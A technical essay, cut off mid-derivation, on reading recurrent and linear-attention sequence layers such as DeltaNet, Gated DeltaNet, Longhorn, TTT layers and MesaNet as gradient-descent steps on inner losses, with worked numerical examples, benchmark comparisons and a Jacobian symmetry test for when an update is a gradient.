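# Recurrent hidden-state updates as gradient-descent steps: what the reading explains and where it fails

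## Hidden states, gradient steps and three forms of the claim

A recurrent neural network computes in steps and carries a vector or matrix of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step it combines the hidden state with an input and produces a new hidden state, using the same weights each time. Nguyen, Bertozzi and colleagues (2020), in *MomentumRNN*, write the basic version as

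hₜ = σ(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the input at step t, training sets the weights U, W and b, and σ is a nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent. The difference between the new state and the old one, hₜ − hₜ₋₁, is the residual update. Anyone can compute that difference for any recurrent network. In some designs, though, the network calculates the correction itself and adds it to the old state. The long short-term memory cell (LSTM), a widely used recurrent design, treats its internal memory this way.

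Gradient descent also works by adding one correction after another. It is the standard method for lowering a function L(h) that turns a list of numbers h into a single number. The gradient ∇L(h) collects the partial derivatives of L, one for each entry of h, and points in the direction in which L rises fastest. The method therefore moves the other way:

h ← h − η∇L(h)

The number η is the step size. If it is small enough, L falls at every step until the gradient reaches zero, but if it is too large, the step overshoots and L may rise. Because the two procedures are alike, many researchers interpret the correction to a hidden state as a gradient-descent step on a latent objective, a function of the state that may not appear anywhere in the network's code.

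This literature often uses two refinements of gradient descent, momentum and weight decay. Momentum keeps a fading total of past gradients, p ← μp + η∇L(h), and subtracts p from h instead of the latest gradient alone, so that steps in a consistent direction build up speed. Weight decay multiplies h by 1 − ηλ before subtracting the gradient term, which shrinks h slightly at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² to L, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Cautious Weight Decay*. The penalty has gradient λh, and subtracting ηλh from h leaves (1 − ηλ)h. The equivalence fails for adaptive methods, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately, as *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) points out for the optimiser Adam. A recurrent cell that fades its old state by a constant factor before adding new material has the same algebraic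 form as gradient descent with weight decay.

### Two kinds of recurrence and two losses

The word "step" can mean two things. In token recurrence, each step reads a new element of a sequence, such as the next word or word fragment of a text. The hidden state is a memory, usually of fixed size, so the update has to compress what came before. In a loop, each step applies the same block of layers again while the input stays fixed, and the hidden state is a provisional answer. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, call the first horizontal recurrence and the second vertical recurrence.

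Most current loops are looped Transformers, built from the same kinds of layers as today's language models. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic form in three stages. An opening module turns the input into an initial state, a core with shared weights updates that state a set number of times, and a closing module produces the prediction from the final state. The definition excludes models that gain computation only by generating extra "thought" positions or by carrying a state from one stretch of text to the next. Some looped designs feed a representation of the input back into the core on every pass, while others supply it only at the start. Any latent objective can differ between inputs if the input is fed back, but otherwise all inputs share the same objective and determine only the initial state.

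The gradient reading also involves two losses. The outer loss trains the network's weights, and for a language model it is usually the error in predicting the next token. The inner loss is what the hidden-state updates reduce, on the gradient reading. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, distinguish the two by which parameters each gradient changes. In their test-time training (TTT) layers, the hidden state is itself the weights of a small model. The inner gradient changes only those weights, while the outer gradient changes all the other parameters of the network. The outer updates stop when training ends, but the inner updates continue with every new sequence. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) uses the same division. Both papers use the terms "inner loop" and "outer loop", which are unrelated to looped networks.

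A low inner loss does not guarantee a low outer loss. A hidden state could reconstruct every previous token and still contain nothing useful for predicting the next one. Training on the outer loss also does not guarantee that the hidden-state updates will reduce an inner loss, unless a designer has built them to do so.

### A running average that is also gradient descent

The smallest useful example has one number h as its hidden state and one number x as its input:

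h ← h + a(x − h)

When a is between 0 and 1, each step moves h a fraction a of the way towards x, so the new value is (1 − a)h + ax. Over repeated steps, an input from k steps ago has weight a(1 − a)ᵏ, which makes h a running average that gives less weight to older inputs.

Let the loss be half the squared gap between x and h, L(h) = ½(x − h)². Its derivative with respect to h is h − x, so a gradient step of size a gives h − a(h − x), which is the update above. Multiplying out the square gives ½x² − xh + ½h². The term −xh pulls the state towards the input, and ½h² shrinks the old state, acting as weight decay with λ = 1. One step multiplies the loss by (1 − a)², so the loss falls for any a between 0 and 2 and rises for a above 2.

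Let a be 0.25, let h start at 0, and let the inputs be 8, 8 and 0. The state moves to 2, then to 3.5, then back to 2.625. The loss for an input is half the squared gap between it and the state. At the third step, the loss for the current input falls from 6.125 to about 3.45, but the loss for the earlier input of 8 rises from 10.125 to about 14.45. Each step lowers the loss for the current input, and the next token then replaces that loss with a new one.

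A different objective covers the whole history. Luxenberg and Boyd (2024), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, write the exponentially weighted average as the number that minimises a sum of squared gaps to all past inputs, with less weight on older ones. In their version the step size starts at 1 and settles towards a constant. The constant-step version above minimises the same kind of sum with one extra term, the squared gap to the starting value of h, weighted by (1 − a)ᵗ after t steps. Each update lands exactly on the minimum of this objective, whereas it went only a quarter of the way to the minimum of the earlier one. Both accounts give identical numbers, so the update alone does not determine which objective is the right one. The weighted sum also changes with every token, because each token adds a term to it.

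If we hold x at 8 and repeat the update, the example becomes a loop. The state goes to 2, 3.5, 4.625 and so on, and after r passes the remaining gap is (1 − a)ʳ times the original. The loss ½(8 − h)² is the same function on every pass, and its value falls each time. A fixed input makes a single lasting objective possible but does not guarantee one, because a loop that leaves a state and later returns to it cannot have lowered any function on every pass.

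This difference limits a claim by Zhu and colleagues, who argue that with gradient-like updates a longer sequence is mathematically equivalent to more optimisation steps on the same layer, and hence to greater depth. In the running average, three tokens give three steps, each on a different loss. The equivalence holds if the tokens are like random draws from one source, because the steps then amount to noisy descent on an average loss. It is not guaranteed for a text that changes subject halfway.

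A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged; in the running average it is h = x. Fixed points depend on the input, as *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) points out, so researchers studying token recurrence have to choose an input to hold constant, often zero. An attractor is a fixed point, or some other set of states, that draws nearby states towards it as the update is repeated. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the update with respect to the hidden state. Its eigenvalues at a fixed point determine whether the point is stable, and *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) applies this test to recurrent networks. For the running average, the Jacobian is the single number 1 − a, and h = x is an attractor whenever that number lies between −1 and 1.

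### Design, rewriting and training

Someone who calls a recurrent update a gradient step may be making any of three claims.

The update may be a gradient step by design, meaning that the designer chose a loss, differentiated it with respect to the hidden state, and built the resulting step into the network. TTT layers are built this way. So is the delta rule, which corrects a memory in proportion to its prediction error, when a designer derives it from a squared error. A reader can verify this claim from the equations alone. Measurements are needed to tell whether the step lowers its loss on real inputs, because the step size may be too large. It is harder to establish whether the gradient form explains the network's performance, and equations can't settle that question.

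The claim may also be true by rewriting, when someone takes an existing update and finds a loss whose gradient reproduces it. The evidence is then a derivation, and its strength depends on how many free choices the derivation made. Nguyen and colleagues set u = U⁻¹Wx, rewrite the basic cell as h ← φ(h + u), where φ(z) = σ(Uz), and propose to regard −u as the "gradient". The algebra is correct whenever U has an inverse. But u does not depend on h, so any loss with that gradient everywhere is linear in h and has no minimum. The function φ then changes the state again, and the descent step does not account for that change. Nguyen and colleagues call this an analogy and use it to design new cells, which is a fair use of it.

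A more flexible rewriting covers loops. In the simplest loop, the new state is the output of the shared block, h ← B(h). In *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call that output the target t, treat it as a constant, and define the loss as minus the inner product of h and t. The gradient with respect to h is then −t. When the step size and the weight decay both equal 1, the old state cancels and the update becomes h ← t, which is the original loop.

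Any update B(h) can be written as a gradient step if the target is set to B(h) and treated as a constant when differentiating. For example, B(h) = −h flips the sign of the state at every step and never settles. With the target frozen at t = −h, the loss ½(h − t)² and step size 1, each flip is a gradient step on a loss constructed for that flip. A derivation of this type therefore doesn't rule out any update by itself. Huang and colleagues say that they freeze the target only to do the algebra. Their rewriting does give a testable design suggestion. If a matrix is applied to the state before the block acts, the transpose of that matrix should map the result back to the state.

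The strongest claim is that training produced a network that behaves like an optimiser, even if nobody derived its update from a loss. Zhu and colleagues come close to asserting this in general when they describe recurrent reasoning methods as "fundamentally performing iterative refinement analogous to optimization algorithms". Good evidence would require a latent objective that a researcher defines without reference to the update under test. On inputs that were not used to choose that objective, the trained network's updates should lower it and point along its negative gradient or a preconditioned version of it. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a symmetric positive-definite matrix, which can change the direction of the step but keeps it pointing downhill.

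Answers that improve from pass to pass are weak evidence for this. Bisection, for example, narrows down the root of an equation by repeatedly halving an interval, and it never computes a gradient. If we perturbed the hidden state and later updates again lowered the proposed objective, that would be stronger evidence.

None of the three claims implies the others. A TTT layer takes gradient steps on its inner loss by construction, but the larger network around it may not behave like an optimiser of any identifiable objective. A plain recurrent cell with no loss in its design might learn to behave like an optimiser through training.

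### What theory, experiment and observation can establish

A proof can show whether an update is the gradient of some function. It can also show that an architecture would carry out gradient descent with certain weights, but not that training finds those weights. Le and colleagues caution that such a construction may rely on extra token positions or a wider hidden state as well as on recurrence, in which case the proof does not establish the result for recurrence alone.

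Controlled experiments show how changing the update affects performance. For instance, Huang and colleagues compare looped models that have the same training budget, effective depth and attention pattern and differ only in how one state turns into the next. A gain in such a comparison supports the gradient reading as a guide to design, but it doesn't show whether the trained model lowers the local loss that inspired the change. Even a clean comparison can change two things at once. In one of their models, Huang and colleagues use the same matrix for reading and writing, which puts the update in gradient form but also removes parameters. The choice of what to hold equal also matters. Le and colleagues warn that a finding at a fixed parameter count may not carry over to a fixed depth.

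Observation studies the trained network without altering it. A standard procedure, which *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) follows, keeps the weights fixed, supplies no input and searches for hidden states that the update barely changes. Researchers then replace the update near each such state with its linear approximation, given by the Jacobian. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) spells out the hypothesis behind this method, that the linear approximations describe well how the network solves its task. Observation can show where states settle and how quickly, but it cannot by itself identify the process as gradient descent, because many other procedures also settle. Even if a measured objective falls from step to step, the fall may be a by-product of some other computation. To find out whether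 the descent matters, a researcher has to disrupt the updates and see whether the answers get worse.

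## Recurrences derived from a loss on each token

The running average keeps a single number, but a language model's memory has to hold many items and return the right one later. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) calls this ability associative recall. Suppose a text contains "Hakuna Matata" and later repeats "Hakuna". A model that has stored "Matata" under "Hakuna" can predict the next word even if the phrase never occurred in its training data.

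In these recurrences, the layer multiplies each token's representation by trained matrices to get a key k, a value v and a query q. Its hidden state is a matrix S. The product Sk is the value that S currently returns for the key k, so the layer stores a pair by changing S so that Sk is close to v. The layer's output is Sq. S stays the same size as the text gets longer, whereas an ordinary Transformer's memory grows because it keeps every past key and value.

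A designer can derive an update for S by choosing a loss that measures how badly S stores a key-value pair, differentiating it with respect to S and taking a gradient step. Wang and colleagues call this test-time regression, because the layer fits a function from keys to values as it processes the input. In their framework, the designer chooses how much each past pair counts, which class of function to fit, and which optimiser to fit it with. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) specifies a layer by only the function class and the optimiser.

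### From an inner product to the delta rule

The simplest loss is −(Sk)·v, which is low when the memory's answer points the same way as the value. Its gradient with respect to S is −v kᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is −vᵢkⱼ. A gradient step of size 1 therefore gives

S ← S + v kᵀ

This is linear attention. Ordinary attention weights each stored value by an exponential function of the match between its key and the query q. Linear attention uses the plain inner product of key and query instead, so the sum over all past tokens becomes one matrix multiplied by q. Its inventors wanted attention that took less computation and did not start from a loss, so the gradient reading rewrites a rule that already existed. In *Longhorn*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) say that they "reverse-engineer" the objectives of linear attention and several other existing models.

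The rewriting exposes a weakness in the update, which is the same whether or not the memory already holds the pair, because the gradient of the loss −(Sk)·v does not depend on S. The loss also has no minimum. Storing the value 2 at the key (1, 0) three times gives S = (6, 0), so the memory returns 6 for that key instead of 2.

Wang and colleagues derive the same recurrence from a different loss, half the squared error, ½‖v − Sk‖², summed over all the pairs so far. At S = 0 the gradient of that sum is minus the sum of v kᵀ, so one step of size 1 from zero again gives linear attention. This step can be far too long. In the example with three identical pairs, it raises the summed loss from 6 to 24. More generally, the output of linear attention can grow without limit as the text gets longer. Wang and colleagues connect this growth to the training instability that other researchers had seen and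 treated by normalising the output.

The delta rule comes from the squared error on the current pair alone, ½‖v − Sk‖². The gradient is −(v − Sk)kᵀ, and a step of size b gives

S ← S + b(v − Sk)kᵀ = S(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. In the expanded form, the first term removes part of the old answer for k and the second writes part of the new value. The rule dates from 1960, when Widrow and Hoff used it to train simple adaptive circuits, and signal-processing engineers know it as least mean squares. DeltaNet is the sequence layer that uses it as a recurrence.

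Multiplying the new S by k shows that one step changes the error from v − Sk to (1 − b k·k)(v − Sk). Designers commonly scale keys to length 1 and keep b between 0 and 1, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − b. With keys of length 1, the algebra alone guarantees that no step raises the current loss for any b from 0 to 2. Steps with b near 2 barely lower the loss, but they are useful for tracking state.

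The guarantee does not cover earlier pairs. Suppose values are single numbers, so S is a row of two numbers, and S starts at (0, 0) with b = 0.5. Storing the value 2 at the key (1, 0) gives S = (1, 0), which leaves an error of 1. The next pair is the value 0 at the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory returns 0.6 for that key, so the update subtracts 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives S = (0.82, −0.24). The memory now returns 0.3 for the second key, which halves the error there. But it returns 0.82 for the first key, so that error grows from 1 to 1.18.

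| | S | Error at key (1, 0), target 2 | Error at key (0.6, 0.8), target 0 | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After storing the first pair | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| After storing the second pair | (0.82, −0.24) | 1.18 | 0.3 | 0.741 |

The step lowered the loss it was derived from but raised the total loss. In general, a delta-rule step changes the output for another key k′ by b(v − Sk)(k·k′), so it is guaranteed to leave a stored pair unchanged only if that pair's key is perpendicular to the new one. A 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys, and texts usually have many more tokens than that.

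Linear attention would have done worse on the second pair and better on the first. Because a value of 0 makes v kᵀ zero, S would have stayed at (1, 0), and the memory would still have returned 0.6 for a key whose value is 0. The matrix S = (2, −1.5) stores both pairs perfectly. The delta rule would approach it if the two pairs kept alternating, but the recurrence processes each token of a text only once.

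### Forgetting as weight decay

With the weight-decay penalty (λ/2)‖S‖², where ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of S, a step of size b on the inner-product loss becomes

S ← (1 − bλ)S + b v kᵀ

With g = 1 − bλ, this is gated linear attention, S ← gS + b v kᵀ. The forgetting gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) derives the update in this direction, setting λ to (1 − g)/b. The gate is thus weight decay whose strength changes from token to token.

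The penalty gives the loss a minimum at S = v kᵀ/λ, where the memory would hold only the current pair. Earlier pairs survive only because the layer takes a single short step. A low per-token loss therefore can't be the whole purpose of such a layer, since what it remembers also depends on the starting point and the step size.

Wang and colleagues derive forgetting from a different objective. They keep the squared error on every past pair and multiply each pair's error by all the gates after it, so that old errors count for less. Ignoring the correlations between the keys in the solution gives the gated recurrence. Both derivations give the same recurrence, but it approximates something different in each, because the earlier objective favors a small S, while this one allows a large S as long as it fits recent pairs.

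Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combine the gate with the delta rule. Their argument is that the delta rule edits one association at a time and cannot clear the memory when a text changes subject, while a gate alone fades everything equally. Their layer, Gated DeltaNet, uses

S ← gS(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ

This is close to weight decay on the squared error, but weight decay uses the error at the old S, whereas Gated DeltaNet first shrinks S to gS and then takes a delta-rule step from there. For example, if g = 0.5, b = 1 and S = (2, 0), S already returns the correct value of 2 for the key (1, 0). The error is therefore zero under weight decay, so the update only halves S, which then returns 1. Gated DeltaNet halves S first, which makes the error 1, and the delta-rule step then restores the returned value to 2.

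Yang and colleagues tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on retrieving one item from a long text. On the easiest task, recalling a pass-key from 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8%, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba2, which has a gate but no delta rule, 30.4%. On finding a number in 4,000 tokens of other text, DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. Adding a gate to DeltaNet, which lets it forget, lowers accuracy when there is little to forget but raises it greatly when there is a lot of other material to store. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet use the same per-token squared-error loss, so the loss alone could not have predicted either result.

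### Solving one token's problem exactly

A gradient step can overshoot if the key is long. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their Longhorn layer by writing down a small problem for each token and solving it outright. The new S should minimise

‖S − S_old‖² + b‖v − Sk‖²

The first term keeps the memory near its old state, and the second makes it fit the new pair. Setting the derivative to zero gives S = S_old + b(v − Sk)kᵀ. This looks like the delta rule, except that the error on the right belongs to the new S. Multiplying both sides by k shows that the new error equals the old one divided by 1 + b k·k, and substituting that back gives

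S = S_old + ε(v − S_old k)kᵀ, with ε = b/(1 + b k·k)

The exact solution is therefore a delta-rule step with a bounded step size. For a key of length 3 and b = 0.5, the plain delta rule multiplies the error by −3.5, which makes it larger and flips its sign. The exact solution multiplies it by about 0.18. However long the key, the error shrinks and keeps its sign. (Longhorn lets b differ between the rows of S, which changes nothing in the argument.)

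The layer that Liu and colleagues trained approximates this formula by keeping only the diagonal of k kᵀ, because multiplying many matrices of the form I − ε k kᵀ is slow to do in parallel. The approximation breaks the guarantee. For example, when S = (4, −3), the key is (0.6, 0.8) and the value is 0, the memory already returns 0, so the exact solution leaves S unchanged. With b = 0.5, the diagonal version moves S to (3.52, −2.36), which returns 0.224 instead of 0.

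At 1.3 billion parameters, Longhorn needed 1.8 times less training data than Mamba, an established recurrent design, to reach the same quality, and it handled texts up to 16 times longer than those in training. These results come from the diagonal version, which does not solve the per-token problem exactly. They show that the derivation led its designers to a good layer, but they are not evidence that an exact solution helps.

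### Small networks and richer optimisers

All the recurrences so far have a linear memory, a matrix S that maps a key k to Sk. The TTT layers of Sun and colleagues replace S with a small neural network f, whose weights W are the hidden state. For each token, the layer runs f on the key and backpropagates the squared error between the output and the value to get a gradient for W. It then takes a gradient descent step on W and runs the updated f on the query to produce the layer's output. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) points out that if f is a single linear layer, this update is the delta rule.

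A small network can fit relations between keys and values that no matrix can, but it is harder to train quickly. Each gradient depends nonlinearly on W, so the layer cannot compute many steps in parallel. The usual remedy is to split the text into chunks and compute all of a chunk's gradients using the weights from the start of that chunk. This weakens the error correction. If the two pairs of the earlier example fall in one chunk, the layer computes both gradients at S = (0, 0), where the second pair has no error. The result is S = (1, 0), the same as linear attention with a step size of 0.5.

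Changing how the memory produces its output also changes the recurrence. In *Lattice* (Karami and Mirrokni, 2025), the memory is a matrix, and the layer scales each column to length 1 before using it. A column's length then has no effect on the loss, so each gradient step adds only a vector perpendicular to the current column. Karami and Mirrokni interpret this as writing only new information. The rule follows from the loss, without a separate gate.

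Other designs keep the squared error but change the optimiser. Titans (2024) adds momentum to the chunked gradient step, so its hidden state includes a fading total of past gradients as well as the weights. Each of those gradients comes from a different token's loss, whereas in ordinary training they all come from the same loss. In the two-key example, if momentum carries over half of the previous step, the second update gives S = (1.32, −0.24). The error at the first key falls from 1 to 0.68, while the error at the second stays at 0.6. The second step continues to write the first pair and makes no progress on the current loss, but the summed loss falls from 0.68 to about 0.41. Plain gradient descent reduced the current loss but raised the summed loss.

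ATLAS, from 2025, changes the loss as well. It sums the squared error over a sliding window of recent tokens, so each step accounts for several pairs at once. Its optimiser, Muon, accumulates momentum and applies a few rounds of the Newton–Schulz matrix iteration before taking the step. The iteration pushes the singular values of the momentum matrix towards 1, so directions with a weak gradient get about as large a correction as those with a strong one.

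### Solving the accumulated regression

MesaNet goes furthest towards taking the regression at face value. At every token it looks for the matrix that minimises the squared error over the whole text so far, with old errors discounted by the forgetting gates and a penalty on the size of S. von Oswald and colleagues show that the layer can do this without storing the past tokens, because the solution depends on only two running sums:

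G ← gG + b v kᵀ  and  H ← gH + b k kᵀ

The best matrix is G(H + Λ)⁻¹, where the diagonal matrix Λ sets the strength of the penalty. The layer outputs this matrix multiplied by q.

Without forgetting, and with b = 1, the best matrix changes from token to token according to

S ← S + (v − Sk)kᵀ(H + Λ)⁻¹

This is the delta rule's gradient, preconditioned by the inverse of H + Λ. In the two-key example with a negligible penalty, the memory reaches (2, 0) after the first pair. From there, the plain delta rule would move it along the new key's direction, (0.6, 0.8). The preconditioned step instead moves it along (0, 1) to (2, −1.5), which stores the second pair without changing the output for the first key.

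MesaNet stores G and H rather than this best matrix. Both grow by addition, and G follows exactly the recurrence of gated linear attention. The optimisation happens when the layer reads its memory. For each query q, it solves (H + Λ)x = q with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate of x over up to 30 rounds, and then outputs Gx. H and q stay fixed during those rounds, so each round lowers the same function of x, ½xᵀ(H + Λ)x − q·x.

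von Oswald and colleagues compared this layer with one-step updates in models that shared the same architecture, parameter count, data and data order, with a separately tuned learning rate for each. The figures here are for models of about 400 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity measures the error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. The recall score is the average accuracy on six tests of retrieving information from the text. The reasoning score averages four benchmarks on which access to more context helps.

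| Sequence layer | Perplexity | Recall (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 12.61 | 36.50 | 39.45 |
| DeltaNet | 12.59 | 35.19 | 39.72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 12.44 | 35.96 | 40.19 |
| MesaNet | 12.34 | 39.30 | 40.88 |
| Transformer | 12.40 | 49.95 | 42.15 |

MesaNet beats every one-step update in the table on all three measures. Its lead in perplexity is small and disappears at 145 million parameters, where MesaNet and Gated DeltaNet both score 16.05. Its lead in recall is clearer, at nearly three points over the best one-step update, but shrinks to 1.3 points at a billion parameters (41.79% against 40.46% for DeltaNet). The Transformer, which keeps every key and value, is more than ten points ahead in recall at both sizes.

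The comparison among the one-step updates gives less support to the regression account. Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet both have forgetting gates and differ mainly in whether the update corrects an error. The correction improves perplexity but not recall, even though recall is what the squared error is supposed to measure.

It is unclear how much of MesaNet's gain comes from solving the regression well, because the layer carries an additional matrix, H, and uses many times the computation of gated linear attention. A test on a trained billion-parameter model gives more direct evidence. Cutting the number of solver rounds made the model's predictions worse, especially late in the text. When the solver instead stopped as soon as its error was small enough, the model matched its full performance with about 9 rounds on average. Accurate solutions evidently improve the predictions of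 a network trained with them, though a network trained with fewer rounds might have adapted to less accurate ones.

The choice of loss mattered more than how precisely the layer minimized it. An earlier version of the layer also solved its regression exactly, but it could not train with forgetting gates, so the regression covered the entire past. At the 400-million scale, its perplexity was about 3.2 points (23%) worse, far behind every one-step update in the table.

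These losses and optimisers give the following recurrences. Here μ is the fraction of momentum carried over, P the accumulated gradient, ∇ the gradient of the loss in the same row, and NS the Newton–Schulz iteration.

| Design | Loss | Optimiser | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | −(Sk)·v | one gradient step of size 1 | S ← S + v kᵀ |
| Gated linear attention | −(Sk)·v + (λ/2)‖S‖² | one gradient step | S ← gS + b v kᵀ, with g = 1 − bλ |
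| DeltaNet | ½‖v − Sk‖² | one gradient step | S ← S(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | ½‖v − Sk‖² | shrink S, then one gradient step | S ← gS(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ |
| Longhorn, before the diagonal approximation | ‖S − S_old‖² + b‖v − Sk‖² | exact solution | S ← S(I − ε k kᵀ) + ε v kᵀ, with ε = b/(1 + b k·k) |
| TTT layer | ½‖v − f(k)‖², summed over a chunk | one gradient step per chunk | W ← W − b∇ |
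| Titans | as for the TTT layer | gradient step with momentum | P ← μP + b∇, then W ← W − P |
| ATLAS | squared error over a sliding window | Muon | P ← μP + ∇, then W ← gW − b NS(P) |
| MesaNet | discounted squared error over all tokens, plus a size penalty | conjugate gradient, close to exact | G ← gG + b v kᵀ and H ← gH + b k kᵀ; output G(H + Λ)⁻¹q |

### Delta-rule layers in language models

The delta rule was slow to train, so it saw little use for some years. According to Liu, Elflein and colleagues, a method for computing it in parallel over chunks of text made it practical, and many recent architectures have adopted it. Among the models released in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four sequence layers and full attention in the fourth. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has the same three-to-one mix, but its variant of Gated DeltaNet gives each key dimension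 its own forgetting gate. RWKV-7, which has no attention layers, uses a generalised delta rule. Alibaba kept Gated DeltaNet for Qwen3.5 in 2026.

The recall gap between MesaNet and the Transformer may explain why Alibaba and Moonshot keep some full attention in their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer designs of their leading models, so it is not publicly known whether they contain delta-rule layers.

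### What the outer loss decides

In all these designs the inner loss has a fixed form, but it depends on trained weights. The matrices that turn a token into a key, a value and a query are learned in training, as are those that set b and g. In Lattice, for example, Karami and Mirrokni train the key matrix on the outer loss and keep it frozen while the layer reads a text. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the outer training as "determining which optimization problems must be solved at inference time".

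This leaves training on the outer loss a lot of freedom. It can set b close to 0 for a token, so that the layer ignores that token's inner loss however large it is. It can also make the values anything that helps later layers, including quantities with no obvious connection to the word being read. The query does not appear in the inner loss. A perfect fit guarantees the right answer when the query equals a stored key, but nothing in the inner loss requires the trained network to produce such queries.

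Even the size of the inner loss is partly arbitrary, because two networks with identical outputs can have very different inner losses. Suppose an invertible matrix A multiplies every value in a DeltaNet layer. If S starts at zero, the recurrence produces AS in place of S at every step. If the next operation is a trained matrix, that matrix can absorb A⁻¹, and the network computes exactly what it did before. But the squared errors change from ‖v − Sk‖² to ‖A(v − Sk)‖², which may be a hundred times larger or smaller.

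The inner loss is therefore the designer's choice about the form of an update, not a goal that the model has stated or that training has instilled. Liu, Elflein and colleagues report that some TTT models work about as well when trained with gradient ascent on this loss, and get worse when given extra inner steps.

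## When a recurrent update is the gradient of anything

Differentiating a loss always gives an update, but some updates are not the gradient of any loss, and a short calculation shows which ones. For a fixed input, let F(h) be the new hidden state and d(h) = F(h) − h the residual update. In a loop, the same d describes every pass, while in token recurrence it describes how one token would change any possible hidden state.

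### The symmetry test

Suppose that d(h) = −∇L(h) for some smooth function L, with the step size absorbed into L. The (i, j) entry of the Jacobian of d is then −∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so this equals the (j, i) entry, and the Jacobian is symmetric. Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems*, use the physicists' term "conservative" for systems with this property.

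Conversely, if d is smooth on a state space without holes and its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, then −d is the gradient of a loss L. L(h) is the integral of −d from a fixed reference state to h, which is the same along every path. For the running average, d(h) = a(x − h), and integrating from 0 gives a(½h² − xh), which is the earlier loss times a, up to a constant. The field (−h₂, h₁)/‖h‖² shows why holes matter. Its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere except at the origin, where the field is undefined, but its integral around a circle centered at the origin is nonzero, so it is not the gradient of any single function.

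A state with one entry always passes the symmetry test, because a one-by-one matrix is symmetric. The sign flip h ← −h is therefore a gradient step on the fixed function h², but the step is too long to reduce it.

The test can also uncover losses that nobody wrote down. In Gated DeltaNet, the update multiplies each row of S by g(I − b k kᵀ), which is symmetric. Integrating gives

L(S) = ½(1 − g)‖S‖² + ½gb‖Sk − v/g‖²

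The Gated DeltaNet update is exactly one gradient step on weight decay plus a squared error whose target is v/g instead of v. Kimi Linear gives each key dimension its own gate, so a diagonal matrix G replaces g. The product G(I − b k kᵀ) is generally not symmetric, so the Kimi Linear update is not a plain gradient step on any loss.

### Updates that fall without following the gradient

A rotation by 90 degrees sends (h₁, h₂) to (−h₂, h₁). Its Jacobian has off-diagonal entries −1 and 1, so it is not symmetric and the rotation cannot be a gradient step. The rotation also cannot lower any function at every step, because four updates return each state to its starting point.

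If we also multiply the result by 0.9, the state (10, 0) goes to (0, 9), then to (−8.1, 0), and each update multiplies the squared length by 0.81. The off-diagonal entries, −0.9 and 0.9, are unequal, so this update is still not the gradient of any function. At (10, 0), the squared length decreases fastest in the direction of the origin, but the actual update, (−10, 9), points 42 degrees away from that direction.

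A third update lies between these cases and plain gradient descent:

h₁ ← 0.5h₁ + 0.4h₂  and  h₂ ← 0.1h₁ + 0.5h₂

The off-diagonal entries are 0.4 and 0.1, so it fails too. But the update is a preconditioned gradient step on L(h) = 0.0625h₁² − 0.1h₁h₂ + 0.25h₂², with preconditioner diag(4, 1). Multiplying the first entry of the gradient by 4 and subtracting the result from h gives the update exactly. In the limit of small steps, any preconditioned gradient step lowers its function, because L changes at the rate −∇LᵀP∇L, where P is the preconditioner. *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm* (2026) derives this identity for one family of such flows.

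| Update | Plain gradient | Preconditioned gradient near the fixed point | Lowers some function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average, a between 0 and 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Third update above | no | yes | yes |
| Rotation shrunk by 0.9 | no | no | yes |
| Rotation | no | no | no |

The difference between the first two rows depends on units of measurement. If we record h₁ in units twice as large, both off-diagonal entries of the third update become 0.2 and it turns into a plain gradient step. Surace, Pfister and colleagues warn neuroscientists about this dependence in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018). Stepping against the partial derivatives is steepest descent only under one way of measuring distance, and a cost function does not determine which way to use. The scale of a hidden unit is also often arbitrary, because later weights can compensate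 for a change in it. Failing the symmetry test is therefore weak evidence against the gradient reading unless there is a reason to prefer the coordinates in which the test was done.

### Hopfield's energy

In the 1980s the physicist John Hopfield found an energy for a whole class of nonlinear recurrent networks. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, set out the version in which the state moves continuously:

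dh/dt = −h + Wφ(h) + c

Here φ is an increasing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, applied to each entry, W holds the connection weights and c is a fixed input. A short step of length η along this flow is the residual update η(−h + Wφ(h) + c). With v = φ(h) for the outputs of the units, the energy is

E = −½vᵀWv − c·v + Σᵢ ∫₀^vᵢ φ⁻¹(s) ds

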